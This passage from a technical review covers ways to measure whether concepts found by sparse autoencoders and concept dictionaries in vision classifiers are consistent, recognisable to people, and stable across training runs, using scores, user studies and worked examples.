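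The selection of images leaves an even larger gap. If a concept is active on 2,000 test images, its score depends only on the strongest 100, and the activation weights favour the strongest of those. The other 1,900 are untested, just as when people inspect only a few maximally activating images. The formula doesn't require this selection. A researcher could calculate consistency separately for bands of activation, as in the test suggested for attribute 24, and also compare the weak responses directly with the strong ones, because weak responses that resemble each other might all show the same wrong pattern.

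### Comparing whole images

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a simpler measure that needs no attribution map. Their MonoSemanticity score compares whole images. ("Monosemantic" describes a unit that responds to only one kind of thing.) They rescale each unit's activations to between 0 and 1, written $\tilde a_n$ for image $n$, and average the cosine similarity $s_{nm}$ of the image vectors over all pairs, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate the unit strongly:

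$$MS = \frac{\sum_{n \ne m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \ne m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}$$

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead. But the paper describes the score as a weighted average and reports values of up to 1.00, which fits the version above.

Dividing by the weights removes the limit that lowers the C²-score of rare concepts, but it can make the scores of rarely active units too high. If a unit is active on only two images, its score is the similarity of those two images. In the widest autoencoders, which had 64 times as many dictionary entries as the layer had channels, the best entry scored 1.00 at every layer. The most likely cause is an entry that responds to a few nearly identical images.

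The average over all entries is more informative. Pach and colleagues explained CLIP's image encoder and used DINOv2 for the comparison. At the last layer, the original channels averaged 0.01. The better of their two types of autoencoder averaged 0.16 with as many entries as channels, 0.23 with four times as many and 0.13 with 64 times as many. Stricter sparsity also raised the average, but the autoencoder then explained less of the variance in the activations. With about one active entry per image, the average was 0.37 and the explained variance was 31%. With 50 active entries, the average was 0.07 and the explained variance was 75%.

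Comparing whole images works badly for patterns that appear in different surroundings. A wheel detector may respond to a bicycle in a forest, a lorry on a motorway and a pram in a kitchen. These pictures have little in common apart from the wheels, so the detector gets a low score even if it never makes a mistake. A detector that responds to random parts of koalas gets a high score because photographs of koalas look alike. The C²-score works better for the wheel detector because it averages the vectors over the regions in the attribution map.

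The MonoSemanticity score also needs a baseline, because a unit that is equally active on all images still scores the average similarity of the whole collection. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this average as the baseline for autoencoders trained on vectors that describe patches of the Earth's surface. Autoencoders whose dictionaries stayed fixed at random directions reached 83% to 87% of the trained autoencoders' lead over the baseline. Most of that lead therefore came from having few active entries per image rather than from learning which directions to use.

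The MonoSemanticity score is also one of the older measures that failed the test by Klotz and colleagues. Its average hardly differed between trained autoencoders, an untrained one and random activations. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that the score was designed for single entries, not for rating a whole autoencoder. It may still help to pick out the most focused entries in a dictionary. But a good average is poor evidence that training found meaningful patterns, unless an untrained autoencoder does clearly worse on the same images. The test did not include the C²-score, for which the same control would be useful.

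### Concepts that appear together

Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, use neither labels nor an outside model. They describe each image by the set of dictionary entries that are active on it, counting an entry as active if it exceeds its average activation on the training images. To score one entry, they take pairs of images that activate it, up to 1,000 of them, and measure how much the two sets overlap. For images with the sets $A$ and $B$, the overlap is

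$$T(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cap B| + \alpha\,|A \setminus B| + \beta\,|B \setminus A|}$$

Here $|A \cap B|$ is the number of entries active on both images, and the other two terms count those active on only one. The formula comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky's theory of how people judge similarity. The Tversky Monosemanticity Score is the average overlap over the pairs. Filus and Pokuciński set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1, so the overlap is the number of shared entries divided by the number of entries active on at least one of the images.

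Suppose a "wing" entry is active on three photographs. The first also activates "beak" and "feathers", the second "beak" and "branch", and the third "engine" and "runway". The first two share two of four entries, so their overlap is 0.5. The third shares only "wing" with each of the others, one of five entries, so its overlap with each is 0.2. The average across the three pairs is 0.3. The third photograph's low overlap with the others shows that the entry mixes bird wings with aeroplane wings.

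However, the same calculation lowers the score of concepts that several classes share. If a "wheel" entry appears with "saddle" and "spokes" on a bicycle and with "cab" and "mud flap" on a lorry, the overlap is again 0.2, although both pictures show wheels. The score measures whether a concept appears with the same other concepts, not whether its meaning stays the same. It is therefore better suited to class-specific concepts, and a low score for a shared concept is a reason to look at the images but not to reject the name.

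Filus and Pokuciński trained autoencoders on vectors from CLIP, DINOv3 (a successor to DINOv2) and BLIP2 (which, like CLIP, connects pictures with text). They compared their overlap score with the MonoSemanticity score, entry by entry, in 18 settings for each model. The correlation was above 0.75 in 16 of the 18 settings for DINOv3, but ranged from 0.22 to 0.90 for CLIP. In one DINOv3 autoencoder, an entry that responded to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food had an overlap score of 0.05 but a MonoSemanticity score of about 0.3.

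They also checked whether autoencoders with higher scores had entries that mattered more to a classifier. They trained a linear classifier on each autoencoder's activations, removed the entries with the largest weights for a class, and measured how much accuracy on that class fell. The table shows the correlation between each score and the loss of accuracy after removing four entries.

| Model | Overlap score | MonoSemanticity score |
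|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| CLIP | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| BLIP2 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The overlap score did better only for CLIP. All these correlations may also be partly due to sparsity. An autoencoder with few active entries per image must concentrate information in them, so removing four does more damage. It also has a higher minimum overlap between images that activate the same entry. If two images share only one entry, their overlap is 1/19, or about 0.05, with ten active entries per image, and 1/127, or less than 0.01, with 64. Researchers could separate these effects by comparing autoencoders with the same number of active entries.

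### Biases of the outside model

The scores depend on how the outside model represents similarity, and average similarity differs greatly between models. Filus and Pokuciński found a mean cosine similarity between pictures of 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.07 for DINOv3, and the MonoSemanticity scores computed with these models followed the same order. Pach and colleagues scored the same channels with two outside models and got about 0.01 with DINOv2 and 0.48 with a smaller version of CLIP.

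The same autoencoder averaged 0.23 with DINOv2 and 0.62 with CLIP, but comparing it with a baseline largely removes this difference. Using the channels' score as the baseline, we can divide the autoencoder's gain over the channels by the largest gain possible, which is 1 minus the channels' score. The result is similar for both models, at 22% with DINOv2 and 27% with CLIP.

The kind of similarity a model represents is harder to correct for. FaCT's earlier layers contain concepts for yellow, red dots and curves. A "yellow" detector that responds to a school bus and a flower is consistent, but DINOv2 may give the two regions different vectors because they belong to different objects, so a good colour detector could get a low C²-score. The QuickDraw attribute that responds to dogs' ears and lions' manes has the same problem, because its score would depend on whether the second network represents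 the strokes or the body parts. Researchers could reduce this problem by using a second measure for simple patterns, such as the average colour of the highlighted pixels.

Different measures can also rank the same dictionaries differently. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared several common measures for vision autoencoders, including reconstruction quality, sparsity and the MonoSemanticity score. They found that these measures correlated neither with one another nor with a test of their own, which works as follows:

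1. A captioning model describes each patch of an image in words.
2. A language model receives the captions and activations for five of the ten images that activate an entry most, and writes a description of what the entry detects.
3. A language model uses this description to predict the entry's activation on every patch of the other five images and of five random ones.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

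This is closer to the way people use a concept's name, because it checks whether a description based on some images still works on others. Including random images also makes it possible for the description to fail. But the language model works only from captions, so it can't recognise a pattern that the captions leave out. The check also makes little use of moderate activations, as before.

The most serious objection is that the outside model may confuse the same patterns as the classifier. The hypothetical detector B from earlier responds to sleeves on pullovers and to the dark line of the front opening on coats. If the outside model also gives these two patterns similar vectors, the detector gets a high score and keeps its wrong name. The risk is greatest when the two models are closely related. Filus and Pokuciński computed each autoencoder's MonoSemanticity score with the same model whose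 vectors the autoencoder was trained on, so patterns that model confuses also count as similar in the score. The C²-score is safer because it pairs a classifier trained on class labels with DINOv2, which was trained without them. Both learned from photographs, though, and may still confuse some of the same patterns.

Repeating the comparison with several outside models helps only if their mistakes differ. Both the C²-score and the MonoSemanticity score agree to some extent with people's ratings, which is more independent evidence, but an average over many concepts can hide the few that all the networks confuse. A more direct test would create concepts known to be wrong by merging two detectors, such as one for sleeves and one for front openings, and check whether the score drops. The test is useful when the classifier itself tends to mix up the two patterns, whereas merging wheels with grass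 would make it too easy.

A researcher could use the edited bird photographs from Klotz and colleagues for a similar test of DINOv2 alone. For a pair in which a plain breast becomes spotted, this would mean comparing DINOv2's average vector for the breast before and after the edit. If the vector hardly changes, the C²-score can't show whether a "spotted breast" concept is responding to the spots or just to the breast.

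## What people recognise in the concepts

People read the explanations, so researchers have tested whether people recognise the concepts, which comparisons by an outside vision model don't show. Some researchers have asked people whether a description or a set of pictures makes sense to them. Others have asked people to predict how a detector will respond to a new image, which is harder and more informative.

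### Does the description fit?

Parekh and colleagues surveyed 20 people about ten of FLINT's QuickDraw attributes, which formed 17 relevant class-attribute pairs. Seventeen respondents were aged 24 to 31, and at least 16 had a master's degree or higher in a field close to computer science, electrical engineering or statistics.

For each attribute, respondents saw the three training drawings that activated it most in each relevant class, the optimised versions of those drawings, and a written description. They then rated how much they agreed that the patterns in the optimised versions "can be meaningfully associated to the textual description", or answered "don't know".

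The researchers wrote the descriptions from their own understanding of the attributes and deliberately made four of the ten wrong. The wrong ones mostly mentioned a part or feature of the correct class that the optimised pictures did not emphasise. If the pictures emphasised a cat's ears, for example, a wrong description might mention its tail. The table gives the answers as percentages.

| Description | Agree or strongly agree | Don't know | Disagree or strongly disagree |
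|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 77.5 | 10.0 | 12.5 |
| Wrong | 8.8 | 7.5 | 83.7 |

The wrong descriptions make this result much more convincing, because people who accepted any plausible statement about cats would have accepted the tail as well as the ears. The respondents must have looked at what the pictures emphasised.

Twenty people judged six correct descriptions, and 27 of their 120 answers were "don't know" or some form of disagreement. The averages don't show whether those 27 answers were spread evenly or whether 20 of them concerned a single attribute that nobody recognised. Respondents also gave only one answer per attribute, even if the attribute was relevant to several classes. Someone judging an attribute that responds to dogs' ears and lions' manes might agree with the description "ears" because it fits the dogs.

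The survey tested only whether a supplied description fitted selected pictures. Respondents didn't have to work out the concept themselves, which is harder, or find it in new drawings. The survey therefore supports the names as descriptions of these pictures, but it doesn't show that the names are still correct when they are used to explain another image.

### Ratings with and without maps

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues randomly selected 100 concepts from an early layer of FaCT's DenseNet-121 and 100 from a late layer, along with 30 channels from each depth as a baseline. For each one, participants saw the ten images that activated it most, without a description, and rated how interpretable and consistent it was from 1 to 5.

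The researchers also tested whether input attribution maps helped. They made two versions of the figure for each FaCT concept, one with maps and one without, and no participant saw both. Including the figures for channels, there were 460 figures, which they divided among ten groups of participants. Thirty-eight volunteers completed the survey, each rating 46 figures.

The instructions to participants included examples of good and bad concepts. In one bad example, the images all contained something black, but the map highlighted only some of the black areas, so "black" could not be the right name. This example is useful because people can nearly always find something that ten images have in common.

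Participants found FaCT's concepts much more interpretable than the channels at both depths. The maps raised ratings on average, most of all for early layers, where the gain was about 0.5 points. Ratings rose far more for some simple patterns, by 2.5 points for a concept for upward-facing curves and by 3 for a background concept. The curve concept probably benefited because a curve can be anywhere in a photograph, and without a map the viewer sees ten unrelated scenes.

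The average gain may be overstated, however. The published comparison covers only concepts with an average rating of 2.5 or less without maps, and each version of a figure had only about four raters. Some of these concepts probably scored low because their raters happened to be strict, and four other people would have rated them higher even without maps. This effect alone doesn't easily explain why early layers gained more than late ones.

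Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also used the ratings to check the C²-score. For each participant, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the person's ratings of late-layer concepts and the concepts' C²-scores. This correlation is 1 when the two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. It was positive for all 38 participants, above 0.4 for 33 and above 0.7 for 20.

These correlations are too high to be due to chance. If the groups were balanced, each person rated about 20 late FaCT concepts, and someone giving random ratings would exceed 0.4 only about 4% of the time. But both the score and the participants' ratings were based only on strongly activating images. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also note that they designed the study to compare concepts, and that a study dedicated to the C²-score could reveal more.

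A more basic weakness of ratings is that they don't show when a confident person is wrong. A participant might give a concept a 5 because all ten images seem to show long sleeves, when the detector is responding to the garment's outline.

### Predicting which image activates a concept

A prediction task can reveal such mistakes. Participants study the images that represent a concept in general, then predict how the detector will respond to a new image. Their predictions can be checked against the detector's actual response, so the task tests the step from a global explanation to a local one, which a rating does not.

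*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) used an early version of this task. Participants saw reference images for a channel and chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. Real photographs helped them more than synthetic reference images did. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) applied the task to many more networks. Participants saw nine images with high activations and nine with strongly negative ones, then picked the new image that belonged with the first set.

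When choosing between two images, people can score above the 50% expected from guessing without recognising the concept. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the nine high-activation images with images from the middle of the ranking, which revealed almost nothing about the concept. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could rule out an image that resembled the low-activation set.

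The ResNet's original score was higher than the transformer's (83% versus 80%), but it was 23 points above its measured baseline, compared with about 27 points for the transformer.

The baseline can be even higher. In a pilot for *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), participants compared images with a patch over either the area that mattered to the detector or a different area. Even the control group was right 83% of the time, so the researchers changed where they placed the patches. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports the main study, which had 174 participants. Synthetic pictures from an established optimisation method did not help people significantly more than the control condition, but pictures from a newer method did better. FLINT's pictures also come from optimisation, so this kind of test would show whether they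 help people predict anything.

### Pointing to the concept

Colin and colleagues asked participants to locate a concept in a photograph instead of choosing between two images, so participants could not answer by ruling out the wrong image. Participants first saw a synthetic picture of the concept and nine photographs that strongly activated it, with heat maps. They then saw a new photograph and clicked where they thought the concept was.

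The concepts came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers: two classifiers trained with labels and four general-purpose models, including CLIP and DINOv2. For each model and each of 559 ImageNet photographs, the researchers tested the three concepts that contributed most to the prediction. For the general-purpose models, the prediction came from a linear classifier added on top. Choosing concepts this way makes the task similar to reading a local explanation, because the concept mattered for the new photograph, which need not be one of the concept's strongest examples.

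The score depends on the heat map's value at the clicked point. Let $p$ be the share of the map's pixels with a value no higher than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the same share for the map's average value. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If 70% of the pixels lie below the average, a click on a pixel at the 85th percentile scores 0.75, and one at the 35th percentile scores 0.25.

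A click on a point of average value scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. But on the map in this example, random clicks would score only 0.4 on average, because 70% of them would land on points below the average value. People also don't click at random, and someone who always clicked on the main object might score above 0.5 without understanding the concept. Clicks from people who had seen no examples would be a more realistic baseline.

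The table shows the pointing scores, multiplied by 100. In a separate task, people described concepts in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The agreement column shows how similar different people's descriptions of the same concept were, as judged by a language model. After quality checks, the two tasks had 377 participants in total.

| Model | Pointing score | Agreement | Confidence |
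|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (classifier) | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller classifier) | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People were most confident about DINOv2's concepts, although they located these concepts least accurately and agreed least about what they were. This is a good reason to be cautious about interpretability ratings such as those for FaCT. These ratings differ slightly from confidence in a description, but both depend on how clear a concept seems to the viewer.

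The image classifiers did well, which is encouraging for explanations of such models. Those whose concepts responded to small, well-defined regions tended to score higher, but six models are too few to show why.

Asking people to point can also reveal errors that don't show up when they choose between two images. The hypothetical detector B responds to sleeves on pullovers and to the front opening on coats. Someone who has learned the name "long sleeves" from pullovers will correctly predict that B responds to a coat with long sleeves and a front opening. But when asked to point, that person will click on a sleeve, while the heat map highlights the front opening.

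Every photograph in the pointing task contains a concept that contributed to the prediction, so the task doesn't test whether people can tell when a concept is absent. Chiaburu and colleagues covered this case in a small study that began with 21 participants. Participants saw five strongly activating images for each of two autoencoder entries, one for bare branches and one for water, and named each entry. They then rated the activation of every patch in ten images as low, medium or high. Five of the images activated the entry strongly and five were random.

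Chiaburu and colleagues removed responses in which a participant's names for both entries were missing or very vague. This makes sense for studying how well people apply a name they have found, but it makes the concepts look easier to understand than they are, because a participant's failure to find a name is also evidence about the concept.

### Finding the odd one out

In an odd-one-out task, participants have to pick out the one image that doesn't activate a concept from several that do. De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, used five images, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time. They tested LCBM, a classifier that learns its own concepts. For a dataset with 200 classes, for example, it learned 30 concepts.

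Seventy-two participants each answered 18 questions, in which they found intruders, chose an image to complete a concept's set, and named concepts. De Santis and colleagues compared LCBM with BotCL, an earlier model that also learns concepts without labels. With LCBM, accuracy was up to 25% higher for finding the intruder and up to 64% higher for completing the set, presumably in percentage points, though typical gains may have been smaller. Participants also gave more similar names to the same concept.

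The difficulty of the task depends on which image is the intruder. One LCBM concept responds most to images of large mammals such as bison and bears. If the concept were brown fur, anyone could still spot a teapot among them just by noticing that the other images show animals. A pale mammal would be a better intruder, because only someone who knew that the concept was brown fur would have a reason to reject it.

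For FashionMNIST's long-sleeve attribute, a researcher could show participants four long-sleeved garments from different classes, some with only moderate activations, and one short-sleeved shirt. The researcher could also test whether the meaning carries over between classes by having participants learn the concept from pullovers alone and then look for it in coats.

Testing an individual name takes many answers. With two options, 15 correct answers out of 20 would be convincing, because people who were just guessing would do that well only about 2% of the time. With five options, 8 out of 20 would be enough, since guessing would achieve that about 3% of the time. Colin and colleagues instead spread their trials over many concepts, having found that this gave more stable scores for whole models. But each concept got only about one to three pointing trials, which is too few to assess it well.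 Detailed tests are also slow. Participants in the study by Chiaburu and colleagues took 25 minutes on average for two concepts. At that rate, one person would need more than five hours for a dictionary of 25 attributes.

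## Retraining the dictionary or changing its size

All the checks so far test the concepts in one trained dictionary. A second dictionary trained on the same classifier might contain nothing like the "wheel" concept that passed those checks. The concept would then depend partly on one run of the discovery method, and saying that the classifier has a wheel concept would be misleading.

To test the effect of retraining the dictionary or changing its size, a researcher has to keep the classifier fixed. FLINT's variant for existing classifiers allows this, but its joint training doesn't, because it gives a different classifier on each run. In FaCT, the dictionary is part of the classifier, so changing the dictionary also changes the classifier.

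### Two dictionaries for the same activations

Suppose a layer with two channels has activations (3, 1) for one photograph of a car and (3, 2) for another. Two different dictionaries reproduce these numbers exactly:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\3&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3&1\\3&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

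In each product, the rows of the right-hand matrix are the dictionary entries, and each row of the left-hand matrix gives the amount of each entry in one photograph. The first dictionary contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second contains (1, 0) and (1, 1). Both use two entries per photograph and have no reconstruction error, so the reconstruction loss and a TopK rule with $k = 2$ give no reason to prefer either one.

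But the explanations differ. If the Car logit is the sum of the two channels, it is 4 for the first photograph and 5 for the second.

| | Logit | First dictionary | Second dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| First photograph | 4 | 3 + 1 | 2 + 2 |
| Second photograph | 5 | 3 + 2 | 1 + 4 |

The entry (1, 0) is in both dictionaries, but its contribution depends on which other entries are available. In one dictionary it contributes equally to the two photographs, and in the other it contributes half as much to the second photograph as to the first. Every sum in the table is exact, so more than one dictionary can explain the same logit exactly.

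An $\ell_1$ penalty would favour the second dictionary because its amounts are smaller, but that isn't evidence that it describes the classifier better. More photographs are more useful for choosing between the dictionaries. If a third photograph had activations of (0, 2), the second dictionary would need −2 units of its first entry, which a non-negative method doesn't allow. Patterns are therefore easier to separate if they sometimes appear alone, which wheels and the lower edge of a car's body rarely do.

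*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) cites mathematical results that guarantee recovery of the true dictionary if few entries are active at once, the entries are sufficiently distinct, there is enough training data, and training starts close to the true dictionary. Nobody can confirm the last condition for a real classifier, because its true dictionary, if it has one, is unknown.

### Too few entries

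Parekh and colleagues tried FLINT with only four attributes. On MNIST, the interpreter's predictions then matched the classifier's on 87.4% of images, compared with 98.8% with 25 attributes. On QuickDraw, they matched on 19.5%, compared with 90.8% with 24 attributes and about 10% expected from guessing.

Four attributes could distinguish ten classes, since turning each on or off gives 16 combinations. But most attributes would then have to be on for several classes, including classes that share no visible pattern. The four attributes did mix patterns from many classes.

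The QuickDraw result is too poor for anyone to use the dictionary. The MNIST result is more likely to mislead, because 87.4% agreement might seem acceptable to someone who hadn't looked at the attributes. Merged attributes also make classes appear to share many concepts, since each attribute is relevant to several classes. One way to check a shared concept is to train a larger dictionary. If a "long sleeves" attribute doesn't split when there is room for 50 attributes, the sharing is less likely to be caused by a lack of space.

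### Too many entries

Adding entries to a dictionary can separate merged patterns, but it can also split a single pattern. Suppose half the patches of a lawn have activations of (4, 1) and the other half (4, 3), and only one entry may be active per patch. A single "grass" entry in the direction (4, 2) leaves a squared error of 0.8 on every patch. Two entries, one for each kind of patch, leave no error. If the dictionary has room, training favours the two entries, even if a person would call both kinds of patch grass.

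Dividing a concept this way can change which concept appears most important. Suppose wheels contribute 3 to a Car logit and windows contribute 2. If three entries each supply a third of the wheels' contribution, windows rank first. If ten entries share it equally, each has a relevance score of 0.15, and an explanation with FLINT's threshold of 0.2 would leave out wheels. Adding up the contributions of entries for the same pattern would correct this, but someone would first have to decide which entries belong together.

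Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, attribute part of the problem to the way autoencoders process images. A standard sparse autoencoder encodes each patch separately and sums the loss over patches, so shuffling the patches of an image doesn't change the loss. Nothing in training therefore encourages the autoencoder to use the same entry for neighbouring patches of grass, and the activation map for "grass" can have holes where other entries activate instead. In DINOv2, a patch's neighbours predicted its activations better than the same number of randomly chosen patches from the same image, so the autoencoder ignores useful information.

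Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, divides the description of each patch into a smooth part $s_i$, which should resemble that of its neighbours, and a local part for edges and small objects. The penalty on the smooth part adds up the squared differences between neighbouring patches:

$$\sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} \lVert s_i - s_j \rVert^2$$

For a row of four grass patches, a single entry with an activation of 3 on every patch has a penalty of 0. If two entries alternate from patch to patch, each with an activation of 3 when active, every neighbouring pair adds 9 + 9 = 18, for a total of 54. A similar term encourages the local part to vary between neighbours. The encoder estimates the smooth part of a patch from its neighbours alone, then uses the local part to describe what is left.

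Mencattini and colleagues tested this on DINOv2's activations for ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which every pixel has a label such as "grass" or "ceiling". For each label, they found the entry whose active patches best matched the labelled area, as measured by $F_1$ score. Normalized F1 is this score divided by that of a linear classifier trained to recognise the same label. The table compares the TopK versions of both autoencoders, with 3,072 entries each. Reconstruction is the percentage of the variance in the activations that the autoencoder explains.

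| Active entries per patch | Reconstruction, standard | Reconstruction, spatial | Normalized F1, standard | Normalized F1, spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 61.1 | 45.1 | 58.0 | 67.0 |
| 16 | 70.4 | 52.4 | 57.5 | 65.4 |
| 64 | 83.3 | 61.1 | 52.6 | 61.0 |
| 256 | 91.2 | 69.1 | 48.0 | 57.3 |

In the standard autoencoder, allowing more active entries improves the reconstruction but worsens the best single entry for each label. Choosing the number of active entries by reconstruction alone would give the most fragmented dictionary in the table.

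The spatial version matches the labels better in every row, but it explains 16 to 22 percentage points less of the variance. Mencattini and colleagues found that most of the lost variance is fine detail that changes from patch to patch. Losing that detail may be acceptable for finding lawns and ceilings, but a classifier that distinguishes birds by a thin eye stripe may depend on it. In a model like FaCT, the loss could also lower accuracy.

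Normalized F1 is also a generous measure of consistency, because the $F_1$ score for a label uses only images that contain it. A "grass" entry's score doesn't drop if the entry also responds to green carpets in images without grass.

A second measure, region coherence, measures how much more similar the descriptions of two patches are when the patches share a labelled region than when they don't, at equal distances. It rose from 15.5 to 25.9 with 16 active entries. But blurring can also raise this score. Increasing the weight of the spatial penalties from ten to a hundred times the chosen value typically raised coherence by another 16 points but lowered Normalized F1 by 43.

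They also had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate from 1 to 10 the consistency of the seven images that most activated each entry. The model was not told which autoencoder the entry came from. It gave the spatial version's entries higher ratings for all four types of autoencoder tested. On a second collection of labelled scenes, the gains ranged from 0.14 to 0.73 points. Like the C²-score, these ratings cover only the strongest responses.

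### Fragments and finer concepts

Dividing an entry into several is sometimes useful. Choi and colleagues trained dictionaries on CLIP's activations with their method, ConSDL. A dictionary with 3,072 entries had one entry for golden retrievers, while a dictionary with 12,288 had six similar ones, for features such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. The six were active on partly different images, so they were not just copies of one another.

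Enlarging a dictionary doesn't always split its concepts. Two standard autoencoders kept almost the same retriever entry at both sizes, with cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.99. Across two vision models and two language models, 45% to 55% of ConSDL's repeatable entries had at least two counterparts in the larger dictionary, compared with 12% to 37% for a standard autoencoder with an $\ell_1$ penalty. The number of active entries also rose from about 32 to about 128, so dictionary size may not be the only cause of the splitting.

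How finely "retriever" is divided therefore depends partly on the method. A division is worth keeping if people can name the parts and predict from the names where each will respond. Two "grass" entries would fail this test if they responded to different patches with no visible difference between the two sets.

### Matching two runs

To compare two dictionaries, a researcher first measures the cosine similarity between every entry in one and every entry in the other. An algorithm then pairs the entries one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. In this made-up example, the first run has entries for wheels, windows and fur, and the second has three unnamed entries:

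| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Window | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Fur | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Pairing wheel with X looks best at first, but it leaves window with Y, at 0.30. The highest total comes from pairing wheel with Y, window with X and fur with Z. With $d_j$ for an entry in the first run and $d'_{\pi(j)}$ for its partner in the second, the score for $m$ entries is

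$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \cos\!\big(d_j,\, d'_{\pi(j)}\big)$$

which gives (0.80 + 0.85 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.68. Fur has a partner only because every entry must have one, so the average should appear together with the individual similarities.

A low similarity may also mean that the second run has split a concept. If "wheel" has become "tyre" and "spokes", the pairing can match only one of them to "wheel". Even unrelated dictionaries score above zero, because with thousands of entries some directions are similar by chance. When Choi and colleagues tested a TopK autoencoder on artificial data, it scored 0.18 against the true dictionary, although its activations hardly correlated with the true ones.

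Similar directions don't guarantee similar activations, as the entry (1, 0) showed in the two-channel example. Choi and colleagues therefore also calculate how strongly each pair's activations correlate across test data. This correlation matters more for explaining a single photograph, because the explanation depends on how active a concept is there. FLINT's attributes don't have a single direction in the classifier's activation space, so a researcher would have to pair them by their activations on the same images.

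### How far runs agree

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report similarities of 0.76 and 0.70 between FaCT dictionaries trained with different limits on the number of active concepts. They also cite a figure of about 0.5 from *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) for TopK autoencoders trained with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and can set the order of the training data.

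These numbers don't show that FaCT's dictionaries are more repeatable, because one comparison changed the sparsity and the other changed the seed. Changing the sparsity could make two dictionaries less similar, while starting both from the same weights would keep them more similar. The underlying networks also differ. A fair test would train FaCT's autoencoder and an ordinary TopK autoencoder with several seeds each, at the same sparsity and dictionary size.

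Choi and colleagues compared seven methods under matched conditions, training each with three seeds at three dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity. The table shows the average similarity of directions and correlation of activations between seeds for four of the methods. BatchTopK limits the average number of active entries per input across a batch instead of the number for each input. Matryoshka trains a dictionary whose first few entries must also reconstruct the activations on their own.

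| Method | CLIP, directions | CLIP, activations | DINOv2, directions | DINOv2, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| BatchTopK | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Matryoshka | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| ConSDL | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

TopK autoencoders averaged 0.67 on CLIP, but scored only 0.56 with the largest dictionary and the most active entries. The score of about 0.5 reported in *Archetypal SAE* therefore doesn't apply to all TopK autoencoders.

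Choi and colleagues suspect that an encoder's rough estimates of the activations lead different runs to different dictionaries. ConSDL therefore replaces the encoder with a separate search for the best few entries for each input. It also penalises entries that are active together and point in similar directions. Training the largest CLIP dictionaries took about ten times as long as with TopK. The tests covered only general-purpose models, so the scores may differ for an image classifier.

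Directions can be much more repeatable than activations. An autoencoder that selects its entries one after another averaged 0.82 for directions and 0.49 for activations across all four models. Retraining such an autoencoder might produce the same "wheel" direction but change the explanation of a particular car.

Duplicate entries can raise the score for agreement between runs, because many copies of "wheel" in one run match many copies in the next. ConSDL scored 0.85 for directions on CLIP without its penalty on similar entries, and 0.78 with it. Removing duplicates, which made up as much as 41% of the dictionary, lowered the 0.85 to 0.78. Agreement between runs should therefore be reported with the number of distinct entries.

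Some methods restrict the dictionary so that separate training runs produce similar entries. *Archetypal SAE* clusters the activations and builds the entries from the cluster centres. Choi and colleagues could not get stable enough results from it to include them, though this may be due to their settings.

Agreement also doesn't prove that a dictionary is right. A method that returned the same random directions every time would score 1 for direction agreement without learning anything. In artificial data with a known dictionary, Choi and colleagues found that methods whose runs agreed more recovered more of the truth, with correlations of 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for activations. This makes agreement useful evidence for the methods they tested, but real activations may not have the simple structure of the artificial data.

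### A consistent concept that doesn't return

In the largest CLIP dictionaries, about 9,000 of ConSDL's 12,288 entries had an average similarity above 0.7 to their partners in the other runs, compared with about 4,000, or one in three, for the standard autoencoder with an $\ell_1$ penalty. Many of the remaining entries may still have responded to one clear pattern within their own run. Such an entry could score highly when tested with part labels or the C²-score, because both tests compare its responses across images and don't use another dictionary.

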